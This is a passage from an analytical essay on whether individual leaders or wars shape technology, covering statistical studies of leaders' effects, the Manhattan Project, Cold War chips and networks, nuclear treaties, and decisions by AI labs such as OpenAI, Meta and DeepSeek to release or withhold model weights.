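If a leader's death can change the course of a war, some of the effects we attribute to that war were caused by whoever was in charge, so individuals and wars are not entirely separate causes.

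### Telling leadership from luck

Other researchers have challenged the contrast between autocracies and democracies. In *Shrinking dictators*, an early draft of their work on leaders, Easterly and Pennings (2017) report that Johnson and colleagues repeated the 2005 analysis with the next edition of the same growth data. The result reversed, with democratic leaders affecting growth and autocrats not. It is hard to put much weight on a finding that depends on the edition of the data.

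In the later version, *Leader Value Added* (2020), Easterly and Pennings accept that leaders matter in general and try to identify which ones do. Their method comes from research on schoolteachers, where high test scores in one year may reflect a good class rather than good teaching. They take the average economic growth under each leader and adjust it towards growth under a typical leader, with a larger adjustment where growth is noisier.

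Take a leader who serves for four years. In their simulations, Easterly and Pennings give leaders' true effects a standard deviation of 1.5 points, lasting differences between countries 1 point, and yearly luck 5 points. Over four years the variance due to luck is 5²/4 = 6.25, so the leader's share of the variance in average growth is

1.5² / (1.5² + 1² + 6.25) = 0.24.

If growth was 4 points above normal, the best guess is that the leader added about 1 point. Crediting the leader with all 4 would typically be wrong by √(1 + 6.25), or 2.7 points. Assuming that every leader is average would be wrong by only 1.5 points, so ignoring the growth record would be more accurate than giving the leader full credit. With the real data, the best method divides the average by about six.

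Of 650 leaders who had served at least three years, only about 45 had an effect on growth that Easterly and Pennings could distinguish from zero. Seretse Khama of Botswana had the largest positive effect. The most clearly harmful leader was Raoul Cédras, whose overthrow of Haiti's elected president led to severe foreign sanctions. Autocrats were not over-represented among the 45. Their true effects seem to vary more than those of democratic leaders, but growth in autocracies is also much noisier, which makes those effects harder to detect.

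This doesn't contradict Jones and Olken, since a group of leaders can matter even if nobody can tell which of them did. But if we can't tell from years of national accounts whether a particular president helped the economy, a lab's success under one chief executive is weak evidence that the chief executive caused it.

Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, use every change of leader, not only those caused by a death. They first calculate how much of the variation in growth is explained by giving each leader a separate average. Then they shuffle the order of each country's leaders 1,000 times, keeping each leader's time in office the same length, and repeat the calculation each time. If the real order explains no more of the variation than the shuffled ones, the leaders' averages reflect luck and long-run trends.

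The shuffling is necessary because leaders can appear to explain a great deal even when they had no effect. When Berry and Fowler randomly reordered the mayors of large American cities, the mayors "explained" 61% of the variation in employment on average, the same share as in their true order.

The table gives some of their results. The P value is the share of shuffled orders that fitted better than the real one, so a low value is evidence that leaders matter. The last column gives a rough estimate of how much of the variation within a country, state, city, company or team comes from differences between leaders.

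| Leaders | Outcome | P value | Share due to leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| National leaders, all | Economic growth | 0.003 | 24% |
| Countries that were always autocracies | Economic growth | 0.053 | 23% |
| Countries that were always democracies | Economic growth | 0.506 | 0% |
| US governors | Property crime | 0.038 | 18% |
| US governors | Employment | 0.998 | 0% |
| US mayors | Violent crime | 0.690 | 0% |
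| Chief executives | Return on assets | 0.411 | 0% |
| American football coaches (NFL) | Games won | 0.015 | 21% |

The estimate for national leaders implies that a one-standard-deviation increase in leader quality adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, which matches Jones and Olken's estimate. The difference between autocracies and democracies also reappears with different data and a different method, so the reversal that Johnson and colleagues found probably does not settle the question. Countries that switched between the two systems also showed an effect.

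Berry and Fowler's data do include elections, which makes their result for democracies more relevant here. It could mean that institutions stop leaders from doing much. It could also mean, as Berry and Fowler point out, that democracies choose good leaders so consistently that they differ little. In that case leadership would matter a lot, but each leader would be replaceable. Similarly, a company that hired a random person to run it might collapse, even if its second choice would have done as well as its first.

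They found that governors affected property crime and federal aid, and that removing the average difference between Democrats and Republicans left these effects almost unchanged. At least for these outcomes, which person won the election mattered more than which party did.

### Managers and scientists

AI developers run companies, so evidence on chief executives should be more relevant than evidence on presidents, but it is also more disputed. In *Managing with Style*, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) followed top managers who moved from one firm to another, since a manager's effect can't be separated from the firm's if the manager never leaves. If someone borrows heavily at two quite different companies, the reason is probably the manager rather than the company. They found that individual managers accounted for a significant part of the differences in how firms invested, financed themselves and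 organised their work.

Bertrand and Schoar also linked these styles to the managers' backgrounds. Executives from earlier generations seemed more conservative on average, and they found that those with an MBA followed more aggressive strategies. This is closer to evidence about leaders' outlook than the studies of growth provide, since those can't distinguish a leader's beliefs from a leader's competence. But a board that has already decided to expand may hire an aggressive manager, who then gets the credit for the board's decision.

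Berry and Fowler object that the usual statistical methods attribute a firm's growth or decline to whoever was managing it at the time, even when it had other causes. They used data from nearly 600 large American firms to test nine of the outcomes that Bertrand and Schoar had studied. Only one outcome, how much cash a firm held, gave a P value below 0.05. If the nine tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one such result 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%, of the time.

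Berry and Fowler's test could miss delayed effects, because it assumes that leaders affect only the years in which they serve. *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance* (2020) distinguishes chief executives who hold high-level meetings across several parts of the business from those who mostly meet individually with people in its core functions. Firms that hire the first kind perform better, but a new chief executive takes three years to make a difference. The gap in performance seems to come from firms having the wrong kind of chief executive for their needs, since neither kind is better everywhere. With a three-year delay, Berry and Fowler's method would attribute some of a chief executive's results to the successor. So the evidence doesn't show that chief executives are unimportant, but it gives little support to the idea that the typical one transforms a company.

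Growth and profits are totals, so they are poor measures of a technology's direction. Research on scientists comes closer to measuring it. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines what happened to fields in the life sciences after an eminent researcher died prematurely. The 2015 working paper covers 452 such deaths. The dead scientists' collaborators published much less in the field afterwards, while the number of articles by everyone else rose by 8.6% on average. Many of these other authors were new to the field. They drew on different earlier research, and their articles were disproportionately likely to be highly cited.

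An eminent scientist can therefore keep other people's ideas out of a field without forbidding anything, since outsiders seem reluctant to challenge a leader who is still alive. Heads of AI labs might have a similar effect if their choice of method attracts most of the money and talent. But the study also shows that such influence can be temporary, because newcomers entered the field after the leader died. Similarly, if an AI lab abandoned a line of research, its rivals could take it up.

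### What carries over to AI labs

The most useful lesson for AI is that leaders seem to matter more when fewer people can stop them. Big companies usually have boards and shareholders who can replace the chief executive, which may be one reason Berry and Fowler found so little effect from chief executives. But Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta through shares with ten votes each, so the other shareholders can't outvote him. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long held a majority between them at Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. Anthropic, by contrast, gave a trust the power to choose most of its directors. Sam Altman had no voting control to protect him when OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023, though he was back within days.

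If the pattern among countries holds for companies, Zuckerberg's convictions should affect Meta's decisions more than a hired manager's would. This is an argument by analogy, and founder control removes only one constraint. Founders still face competition and the law, and researchers can leave a lab much more easily than most people can leave a dictatorship. Whoever controls the shareholder votes also may not direct the research. At Alphabet, Page and Brin could overrule the head of Google DeepMind, but his outlook may matter more from day to day.

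Nobody can yet properly test whether individual lab leaders matter, because there are too few cases. If five labs had each had two leaders who served for different lengths of time, Berry and Fowler's method would have only 2⁵ = 32 possible orders of leaders to compare. Even a perfect result would then have a 1 in 32 probability of arising by chance. Real labs provide less data, since several have had the same leader from the beginning and contribute nothing to the test. A founder's successor may also be a close colleague with similar beliefs, in which case the change would make little difference even if an outsider would have taken the lab in another direction.

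Jones and Olken had the further advantage of a single measure, growth, that exists for nearly every country and year. There is no comparable yearly figure for what values AI systems have or who controls their use. The answer could depend on which measure is used. Governors seem to affect how much federal aid their states receive but not how many people have jobs, and the head of a lab might similarly decide who can download a model without changing how quickly the industry improves. Leaders who control a decision may still make similar choices. NFL coaches can choose how often their teams pass or run, yet Berry and Fowler found little difference between coaches on either, perhaps because most follow the same rules of thumb.

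## What wars did to technology: the atomic bomb, computing and later restraint

Studies of leaders compare different people in the same job, but a war can change the job. It gives a government reasons to pay for technology that no company would fund, and to take charge of researchers who used to choose their own work. The atomic bomb is the strongest historical case against crediting developers with most of the influence over a technology. A small number of gifted scientists made the bomb possible, and many of them had firm views about how the government should use it, but those views had little effect on its use against Japan in August 1945.

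### From the scientists' warnings to the army

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of the uranium atom, in December 1938, and physicists soon saw that it might make a bomb possible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, initiated a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt about this, which Albert Einstein signed in August 1939. Roosevelt responded by setting up a small Uranium Committee. An essay on the letter, *Dawn of a Thousand Sun*, raises the possibility that without it nobody would have built nuclear weapons, or at least not by the middle of 1945.

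Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, doubts that Einstein's letter to Roosevelt mattered so much. Roosevelt had already heard about fission from others, and by early 1941 the Uranium Committee had concluded that bombs were possible in theory but unlikely to arrive soon. Had nothing changed, he thinks, the United States would probably not have had a bomb by the summer of 1945. The push came from Britain, where the MAUD Committee had found that a bomb would be much easier to build than the Americans believed. The British sent the physicist Mark Oliphant to make sure the Americans understood this. He persuaded Vannevar Bush, the engineer in charge of American war research, and Bush and his colleagues took over the work from the Uranium Committee.

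On this account, a few people could have changed the outcome in 1941. If Bush had trusted the American committee over the British one, and this had delayed the first bomb by even a few months, it would not have been ready until after the date Japan actually surrendered. The discovery of fission depended far less on particular people. Wellerstein quotes the physicist Ernest Lawrence, who wrote after the war that if the Germans had kept fission secret, the Americans would have discovered it within a few weeks.

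Without the war there would have been no MAUD Committee and no reason for Bush to hurry. Scientists in Britain, France, Germany and the Soviet Union also understood fission by 1940, but only the United States built a bomb before the war ended. The others mainly lacked factories, money and freedom from attack, rather than the basic science.

In 1942 Roosevelt gave the Army Corps of Engineers the job of building an atomic bomb. Stine (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, about 15 times the original estimate of $148 million for 1942 to 1944. Nobody knew which fuel could be produced in time, so the army built plants for both enriched uranium and plutonium. General Leslie Groves, who managed the project, recalled that the secretary of war discouraged members of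 Congress from asking about it. In February 1944 congressional leaders effectively gave the War Department a blank cheque. Americans elected a president that November without knowing that the project existed.

Individuals could still affect the timing. The physicist Edward Teller believed that a bad decision by Groves in 1942 about how to make uranium suitable for a bomb had delayed the end of the war by about a year. A former assistant of his repeated this opinion in Scientific American's *An Alternate History of the Atomic Age* while explaining the idea for a novel. According to HistoryNet, the plutonium bomb needed 15 components to work precisely to crush the metal evenly, and success by 1945 was far from inevitable. The government could fund two attempts at once, but it still depended on the scientists to make one of them work.

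War may have affected the direction of nuclear technology as well as its pace. Slow Boring's *The tragedy of the Manhattan Project* argues that without the Second World War, commercial reactors would have come later but developed more sustainably and spread more widely. The essay acknowledges that this is speculation, but it is at least plausible that engineers who started with power stations would have made different choices from those who started with a weapon.

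### The decision to use the bomb

Many of the scientists had joined because they feared a German bomb. Makhijani (2025), in *The Nuclear Road Not Taken*, argues that by December 1944 it was clear that Germany had no viable project, yet the American one sped up so that the bombs would be ready for use in the war. Makhijani writes for a group that campaigns on nuclear issues, and other historians might not accept that a single decision that month ruled out a world without nuclear weapons. The change of purpose still helps to show how much the scientists' motives mattered. The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Los Alamos laboratory at about that time because the original reason for the work had gone, but hardly anyone followed him and the project continued.

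In June 1945 seven scientists at the project's laboratory in Chicago tried to influence how the government would use the bomb. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) proposed demonstrating it in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. They argued against a surprise attack on Japan whether or not countries could agree to control nuclear weapons. If countries could agree, a surprise attack would destroy the trust that an agreement needed. If they couldn't, an arms race was coming anyway, and the United States should delay its start to build up a larger lead.

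The Franck Report predicted that other countries would take three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level. The forecast was good, as the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The report also argued that political leaders should decide whether to use the bomb, and that the decision should not be left to "military tacticians alone", a phrase that a military censor changed.

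The report probably came too late. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) explains that the Interim Committee, which advised the government on the bomb, had concluded ten days earlier that the United States should use it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, and his advisers were not persuaded by the scientists' recommendations, according to Arms Control Wonk (2011). One of those advisers was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos.

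Szilard and 69 colleagues then petitioned President Harry Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after hearing the terms in detail, but the petition did not reach him before the attack. In a poll of 150 scientists at the Chicago laboratory that July, 46% wanted a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender, and 15% wanted to use the bomb in whatever way was most effective militarily. But Oppenheimer, Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and Arthur Compton, the four physicists the government had asked for advice, reported that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. Officials can easily overrule developers who disagree with one another, because they can choose whom to listen to.

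Truman had the authority to stop the attack. He had become president in April 1945, when Roosevelt died, and he inherited the project, its schedule and several senior people who favoured using the bomb. Groves later described Truman's decision as not interfering with existing plans. Roosevelt's death is the kind of event that Jones and Olken used to measure the effect of leaders, but we can't tell whether the change of leader made any difference here.

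It is also unclear how much the attack changed the war. The US Strategic Bombing Survey concluded that Japan would have surrendered by 1 November 1945 without the bombing. HistoryNet objects that although Japan's economy was in ruins, somebody still had to persuade its government to make peace. A demonstration would probably not have prevented the arms race, because the Soviet Union already had a bomb project and spies inside the American one.

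Scientists had more success after the war, when they lobbied against a bill that would have given the armed forces a large role in atomic energy. In 1946 Congress gave control to a civilian commission instead. In 1949 the commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, but Truman overruled them within months. The government took away Oppenheimer's security clearance in 1954.

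The scientists had the most influence before the government committed to building the bomb, when officials needed them to explain what was possible. Once the army owned the factories and the bombs, the scientists could advise but not decide. They could also resign, as Joseph Rotblat did, but the state had thousands of other employees and could keep the work a departing scientist had already done.

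### Research money, chips and networks

The Manhattan Project was one part of a much larger research effort. The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which Bush ran, spent about half a billion dollars on more than 2,000 research contracts with companies and universities, for work on radar, medicines, electronics and much else. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) used data on all the inventions OSRD funded to study the effects of this spending after the war.

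They divided American invention into clusters, each a field of technology in one county, and calculated what share of each cluster's wartime patents came from OSRD contracts. Then they compared how the clusters developed before and after the war. Once the funding ended, clusters with a large share pulled ahead of the others in patenting, and employment and new businesses in high-tech industries also increased around them. These effects lasted until at least the 1970s.

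The OSRD existed for only about six years, so this effect is unusually persistent. Gross and Sampat think it lasted mainly because inventors and firms benefit from being near one another and because early growth led to more growth. They also conclude that the spending permanently shifted American invention as a whole towards the fields the OSRD had funded, which means that the war influenced what Americans invented as well as where they invented it.

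The main weakness is that Bush gave contracts to the places that were best at research, because he wanted to win the war. Some of them might have pulled ahead anyway as electronics became more important. Comparing trends before and after the war removes any fixed advantage these places had, but not an advantage that would have appeared after 1945 without the contracts. The study also can't separate the effect of the war from the effect of the people who ran its research. Bush chose to pay outside companies and universities instead of building government laboratories for everything, and a different administrator might have left fewer clusters behind.

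The American government mattered most to the early chip industry as a customer. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built the first integrated circuit, several electronic components on one piece of semiconductor, in 1958. The next year Robert Noyce of Fairchild designed a version that was easier to mass-produce. The armed forces had meanwhile paid for other ways of making electronics smaller, such as the army's Micro-Module programme, but the state had chosen worse than these two engineers at private companies, whose integrated circuits soon made its methods obsolete.

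But the new chips were too expensive for almost everyone except the US government. The air force wanted them for the guidance system of the Minuteman II missile, and NASA wanted them for the computer that would steer Apollo. According to figures the economist John Tilton published in 1971, the government bought all the integrated circuits that American firms made in 1962, and still bought 37% of them in 1968. The average price fell from $50 to about $2.30 over those six years.

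Engineers designed the chips, but prices fell largely because government orders for missiles and spacecraft gave firms practice in making them in quantity. Fairchild also took a risk by selling some chips below cost to attract civilian customers. Computer makers would have wanted smaller and more reliable circuits even without the Cold War, so chips would probably have come some years later without it.

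The internet's history is similar. President Dwight Eisenhower's administration created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) within the Defense Department in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik. ARPA paid for ARPANET, the network from which the internet grew. In 1966 Robert Taylor, who ran ARPA's computing office, asked the agency's director for money to connect the computers of researchers the office funded, and quickly got about $1 million. The first two sites exchanged a message in October 1969.

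Taylor wanted a network that would let researchers share expensive machines, not one that could survive a nuclear war. Paul Baran of the RAND Corporation had worked on survival earlier, with air force money, and proposed cutting messages into small blocks that could travel by different routes. Donald Davies in Britain independently thought of the same method and proposed a national network, but he got backing for only a local one. The idea therefore did not depend on one person, but a sponsor willing to pay for a network across a continent was much harder to replace. The money was available because of the Cold War, but Taylor, an official interested in computing, decided how to spend it.

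### What the nuclear treaties stopped

Governments have also restrained nuclear technology. In the 1950s people became afraid of radioactive fallout from weapons tests, and the chemist Linus Pauling collected the signatures of more than 9,000 scientists on a petition to end the tests. Eisenhower, a Republican, opened talks on a test ban in 1958, and John F. Kennedy, a Democrat, completed them in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. It is therefore hard to attribute the treaty to the result of the 1960 election.

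The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It removed most of the fallout, but the United States then carried out more tests underground than it had in total before the treaty. France and China didn't sign, and they kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. A 1996 treaty banning all nuclear explosions has never come into force, because the United States and several other countries whose approval it requires have not ratified it. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea began testing in 2006.

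The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allowed five countries to keep nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. The other members promised not to acquire them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five would negotiate towards disarmament. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. By 2025 only nine had them. The other four were India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

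The treaty is not the only reason that fewer countries have nuclear weapons than Kennedy feared. Many countries relied on an American or Soviet guarantee of protection, some gave up weapons programmes under American pressure, and others may never have wanted the expense. The treaty also didn't make the nuclear powers disarm quickly. Their combined stockpiles kept growing until 1986, when they reached about 70,000 weapons. Sixty years after the Franck Report, Vaynman (2005) wrote that its questions about controlling nuclear material and preventing an arms race were still unresolved.

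States failed to prevent the bomb's invention or the arms race, but they later limited who had the bomb and where they could test it. They could do this partly because nuclear weapons are hard to hide. Instruments can detect most underground explosions, and inspectors can account for uranium and plutonium. Franck and colleagues had suggested rationing uranium ore in 1945. The closest equivalent to uranium in AI is probably the advanced chip, since hardly anyone can make one, while anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them.

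### Reasons not to give war too much credit

The atomic bomb is such a dramatic example that it can make war seem more important to technology than it usually is. The historian David Edgerton argues in *The Shock of the Old* (2006) that histories of technology pay too much attention to famous inventions and too little to the technologies people used. He measures a technology's importance by comparing it with the available alternatives rather than with having nothing. For a military invention, this comparison means asking what civilians would have developed, and what the same engineers would have done with the same money in peacetime.

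Edgerton's point applies to all the cases above, but not equally. Without military orders, chipmakers would have relied on a civilian market that was slower to develop. The bomb had no civilian buyers, and a peacetime government would have needed another reason to fund it.

Walton (2019), in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, warns that military historians can slip into technological determinism without noticing. He sees this danger especially in accounts of military revolutions, which often present technology as the force that transforms war. It would be the reverse mistake to assume that every war automatically produces new technology, since Germany was also at war and didn't build an atomic bomb.

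The military analyst Trevor Dupuy thought that armies had to change before new weapons could alter the balance of power, with the possible exception of nuclear weapons. The Dupuy Institute's *Trevor Dupuy and Technological Determinism in Digital Age Warfare* describes his finding that average daily casualty rates in battle had mostly fallen since 1600, even though weapons had become far more lethal, because soldiers changed the way they fought. He could name only six armies in history, from Alexander's to Germany's in about 1940, whose tactics clearly suited their weapons.

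If Dupuy was right, the bomb is the least typical weapon to model AI on. The value of military AI would depend on whether officers reorganised their forces around it, and neither a lab nor a new government can make that happen quickly. This argument would be weaker if an AI system could reorganise the forces itself, but we can't tell from Dupuy's history how likely that is.

### Who pays now

The biggest difference between the bomb and AI is who owns the technology. The US government paid for the Manhattan Project, owned what it produced and was its only customer. Private companies pay for most frontier model development, own the models and sell them to millions of customers. The head of an AI lab can therefore decide not to release a model, while a Manhattan Project physicist in Chicago could only ask the government not to use the bomb.

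Stine compares the Manhattan Project with the Apollo programme and with federal energy research after the 1973 oil crisis. The first two had a clear goal and a government customer. Energy research had several goals, some conflicting, and needed private buyers for what it produced. People generally regard it as the least successful of the three, although in total it cost more than either of the others.

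Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, calculate that the Manhattan Project's peak share of the economy would be worth about $122 billion today. For comparison, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft expect to make $720 billion to $740 billion of capital investments in 2026, by the count in Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. If $122 billion is 0.4% of US gross domestic product (GDP), then GDP is about $30.5 trillion, and the middle of the companies' range is

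730 / 30,500 = 2.4% of GDP.

| Spending | Total cost | Share of US GDP | Who pays | Main customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | $22 billion | 0.4% at its peak | Government | Government |
| Apollo, 1960–73 | $98 billion | 0.4% at its peak | Government | Government |
| Federal energy research, 1974–2008 | $118 billion | 0.1% at its peak | Government | Private buyers |
| Four companies, 2026 | $720–740 billion | about 2.4% | Companies | Mostly private buyers |

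The first three costs are in 2008 dollars and the last is in current dollars, but the shares of GDP are roughly comparable. As a share of GDP, the four companies are spending about six times as much as the Manhattan Project did in its most expensive year. This somewhat exaggerates the difference, because GDP has grown since 2025, the companies also build in other countries, and some of the money goes on warehouses and ordinary cloud computing. The companies are also competing with one another, whereas the Manhattan Project was a single organisation.

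A government could have prevented the atomic bomb in 1941 by not paying for it. It could hardly stop AI that way, because private investment would continue. A state's distinctive power now is to combine what companies have built separately. Berg and Ho estimate that putting American AI computing under one organisation would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power, and would bring progress in computing scale forward by about a year even without other help.

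A developer that no longer needs the state's money may still have to slow down if investors stop believing that AI will be profitable. The Manhattan Project had effectively unlimited government funding and did not face this constraint. The Ukrainian site Finance.ua, citing the Financial Times, reported that the four companies lost almost $900 billion in combined market value after publishing their results for the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet, Meta and Amazon together had spent $45.2 billion more in cash than they took in, compared with a surplus of $36.4 billion a year earlier. Shareholders can't outvote Zuckerberg at Meta, but they can sell their shares, and lenders can refuse to finance the next data centre.

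## Decisions to release or withhold model weights

Publishing model weights is the clearest test of whether one developer's decision can change the course of AI, because a lab's leaders can publish a model they have already trained without raising more money. Investors, by contrast, can stop the lab from building its next data centre. Each decision to publish has a date and immediately affects who has access to the model, and we often know who made it. We can also check who else published a similar model and when, which gives at least a rough idea of what would have happened otherwise.

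Nobody can undo the publication of weights, so Mark Zuckerberg could not revoke Llama 2 the way Donald Trump could revoke Joe Biden's order on AI. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains that a company running a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its safeguards or withdraw the model. The company can do none of this with copies that other people hold. Before publishing the weights, it can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often reverse that training easily.

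The effect of releasing a model's weights, like that of most of a lab's decisions, usually fades once a better model appears. Language models from 2019 are still available to download, but hardly anyone has a reason to use them.

### Bostrom on openness

In 2017, when most labs still published much of their research, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* how more openness would affect the long-term future. He considered the control problem, which is how to make advanced AI do what its designers intend, and the political problem, which is how to get the people it empowers to use it for the common good.

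He expected openness to speed up AI somewhat, but thought its effect on the race to build superintelligence mattered more. If everyone has the same algorithms, labs differ mainly in computing power and data, so the race becomes closer. Suppose a lab has a working system but needs six more months to build and test the means of controlling it. With a year's lead it can wait, but in a close race waiting would let a less careful lab take the lead. A lab would face the same difficulty if the safe version of its system ran a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. The more labs there are near the front, the more likely at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

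Openness makes it less likely that one small group will capture the benefits of AI. Who gains instead depends on what limits progress. If computing power is scarce, governments and others who are already rich or powerful have the advantage. If the last step is a single clever idea, openness helps small teams, because they can add the idea to what others have published.

Openness also lets outsiders look for dangers. Bostrom suggested that their help might improve safety more than capability, since people can more easily fool themselves about whether a system is safe than about whether it works. He thought sharing safety methods was clearly good, but that sharing code and research could be harmful if it made the final stage of the race to build advanced AI more competitive. He called his conclusions tentative.

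Bostrom was writing mainly about code and research. Publishing weights goes further, because anyone who downloads a finished model avoids the cost of training it, although they still need computers to run it. He also noted that a lab's policy of openness doesn't guarantee that it will share future systems if the lab can reverse that policy. Meta's old Llama models, for example, are still available to everyone, but in 2026 the company withheld its best new ones.

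### From GPT-2 to Llama 2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but at first it published only the smallest of four versions. That version had 124 million parameters, the numbers that make up the weights, and the largest had 1.5 billion. OpenAI's own account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), says the company feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in email or fill social media with abuse. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the delay as a way to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

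OpenAI found little evidence of misuse and published the largest version of GPT-2 nine months after announcing it. Two computer scientists from Brown University had already trained and published a copy of similar size in August 2019, so the public went without an equivalent for only about six months.

Withholding a model also depends on everyone who has a copy. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI planned to let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, online before publishing the weights, but somebody leaked them after 12 days.

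In November 2022, Meta published Galactica, a model for scientists. It invented research papers and wrote about the benefits of eating crushed glass, and Meta shut down the public demonstration after three days of criticism. So when Meta released its first LLaMA model in February 2023, it made researchers apply for access and allowed no commercial use. GZERO Media's *Why Meta opened up* reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had proposed the release. Meta's lawyers warned that it could bring trouble with regulators, but Zuckerberg agreed with LeCun. Within weeks somebody leaked the whole model, and Meta's takedown requests didn't stop it from spreading.

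The leak revealed how many people wanted a model they could alter and run themselves. *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024) describes how Meta's leaders began holding weekly calls about whether to publish the next one. LeCun and Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's research lab, were in favour because they thought outside developers would help Meta catch up with its rivals at lower cost. Other executives wondered how Meta could charge for something people were used to getting free, and what the legal consequences would be if someone used it for hacking. Zuckerberg asked people on every side for their opinions and then, LeCun recalls, ended the argument by saying, "Okay, we're just going to do it."

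Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, free for research and most commercial use, though companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission. The decision is good evidence that an individual's judgement mattered. Executives with the same employer and the same commercial interests disagreed, so those interests did not determine the outcome, and another chief executive might have decided differently. But the account of this disagreement comes from LeCun, who got what he wanted and was speaking more than a year later. The anonymous leaker may also be partly responsible for the decision, since the leak created much of the demand that Zuckerberg was responding to.

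### DeepSeek, OpenAI and Muse

In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek published R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, describes R1 as a rival to OpenAI's o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded it through his hedge fund, so he had no outside investors to satisfy. In a 2024 interview, he said that secrecy gives a lab only a temporary advantage, while publishing earns respect and attracts talented people. Alibaba had already published a preview of a smaller reasoning model in November 2024. Without R1, open reasoning models would probably have spread at almost the same time, though perhaps with less attention.

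R1 seems to have changed OpenAI's position on open source. Less than two weeks after R1's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been on the wrong side of history on the issue. In August 2025 it published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

OpenAI's release added little to what people could already download. Epoch AI gives the larger gpt-oss model a score of 141 on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests. Eleven days earlier, Alibaba had published a model that scored 146, although the margins of error overlap. Two days after gpt-oss, OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored 150, and kept its weights private. For customers who were wary of Chinese models, gpt-oss mainly provided an American one.

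Meta, by contrast, did not publish the weights of Muse Spark, the first model from its reorganised AI group, when it launched the model in April 2026. This may have made more difference to access than OpenAI's decision to publish. Muse Spark scored 155 on the ECI, a level that closed models had first reached in February. The strongest open model that month, Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese lab Moonshot, scored 152, which closed models had passed in November 2025. If Meta had published Muse Spark's weights at launch, the best open model would have been about two months behind the closed ones instead of about five. This is only a rough estimate because the scores are uncertain, but no other lab was ready to publish a model that good.

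In August 2026 Meta published Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters. On 15 October it released the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and which Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) presents as the best open-weight model from an American lab. Meta gave it extra safety training before the release, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026). But Meta withheld the weights of Muse Wonder, a more advanced model it had recently launched. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said the company generally doesn't publish its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance.

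Meta claimed only the American record because, as PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* notes, Chinese labs have led in open weights for most of 2026. These labs include Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, so no single founder decides whether strong open models exist. If Moonshot stopped publishing, customers could switch to Z.ai. Publishing probably helps these companies win foreign customers who would not send their data to a server in China. But Alibaba offers some of its strongest models, such as Qwen3-Max, only as a paid service.

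### How far behind open models are

The time it takes for an open model to match a closed one is a fair measure of how much one lab achieves by withholding its weights. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that this lag averaged about three months. For models released since January 2026, it estimates four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight months apart, differ by about the same amount, so a lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in capability.

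Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a similar gap of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. The gap in hacking ability seems to be wider.

| Source | What it measured | Open models' lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
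| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| AISI, models up to June 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

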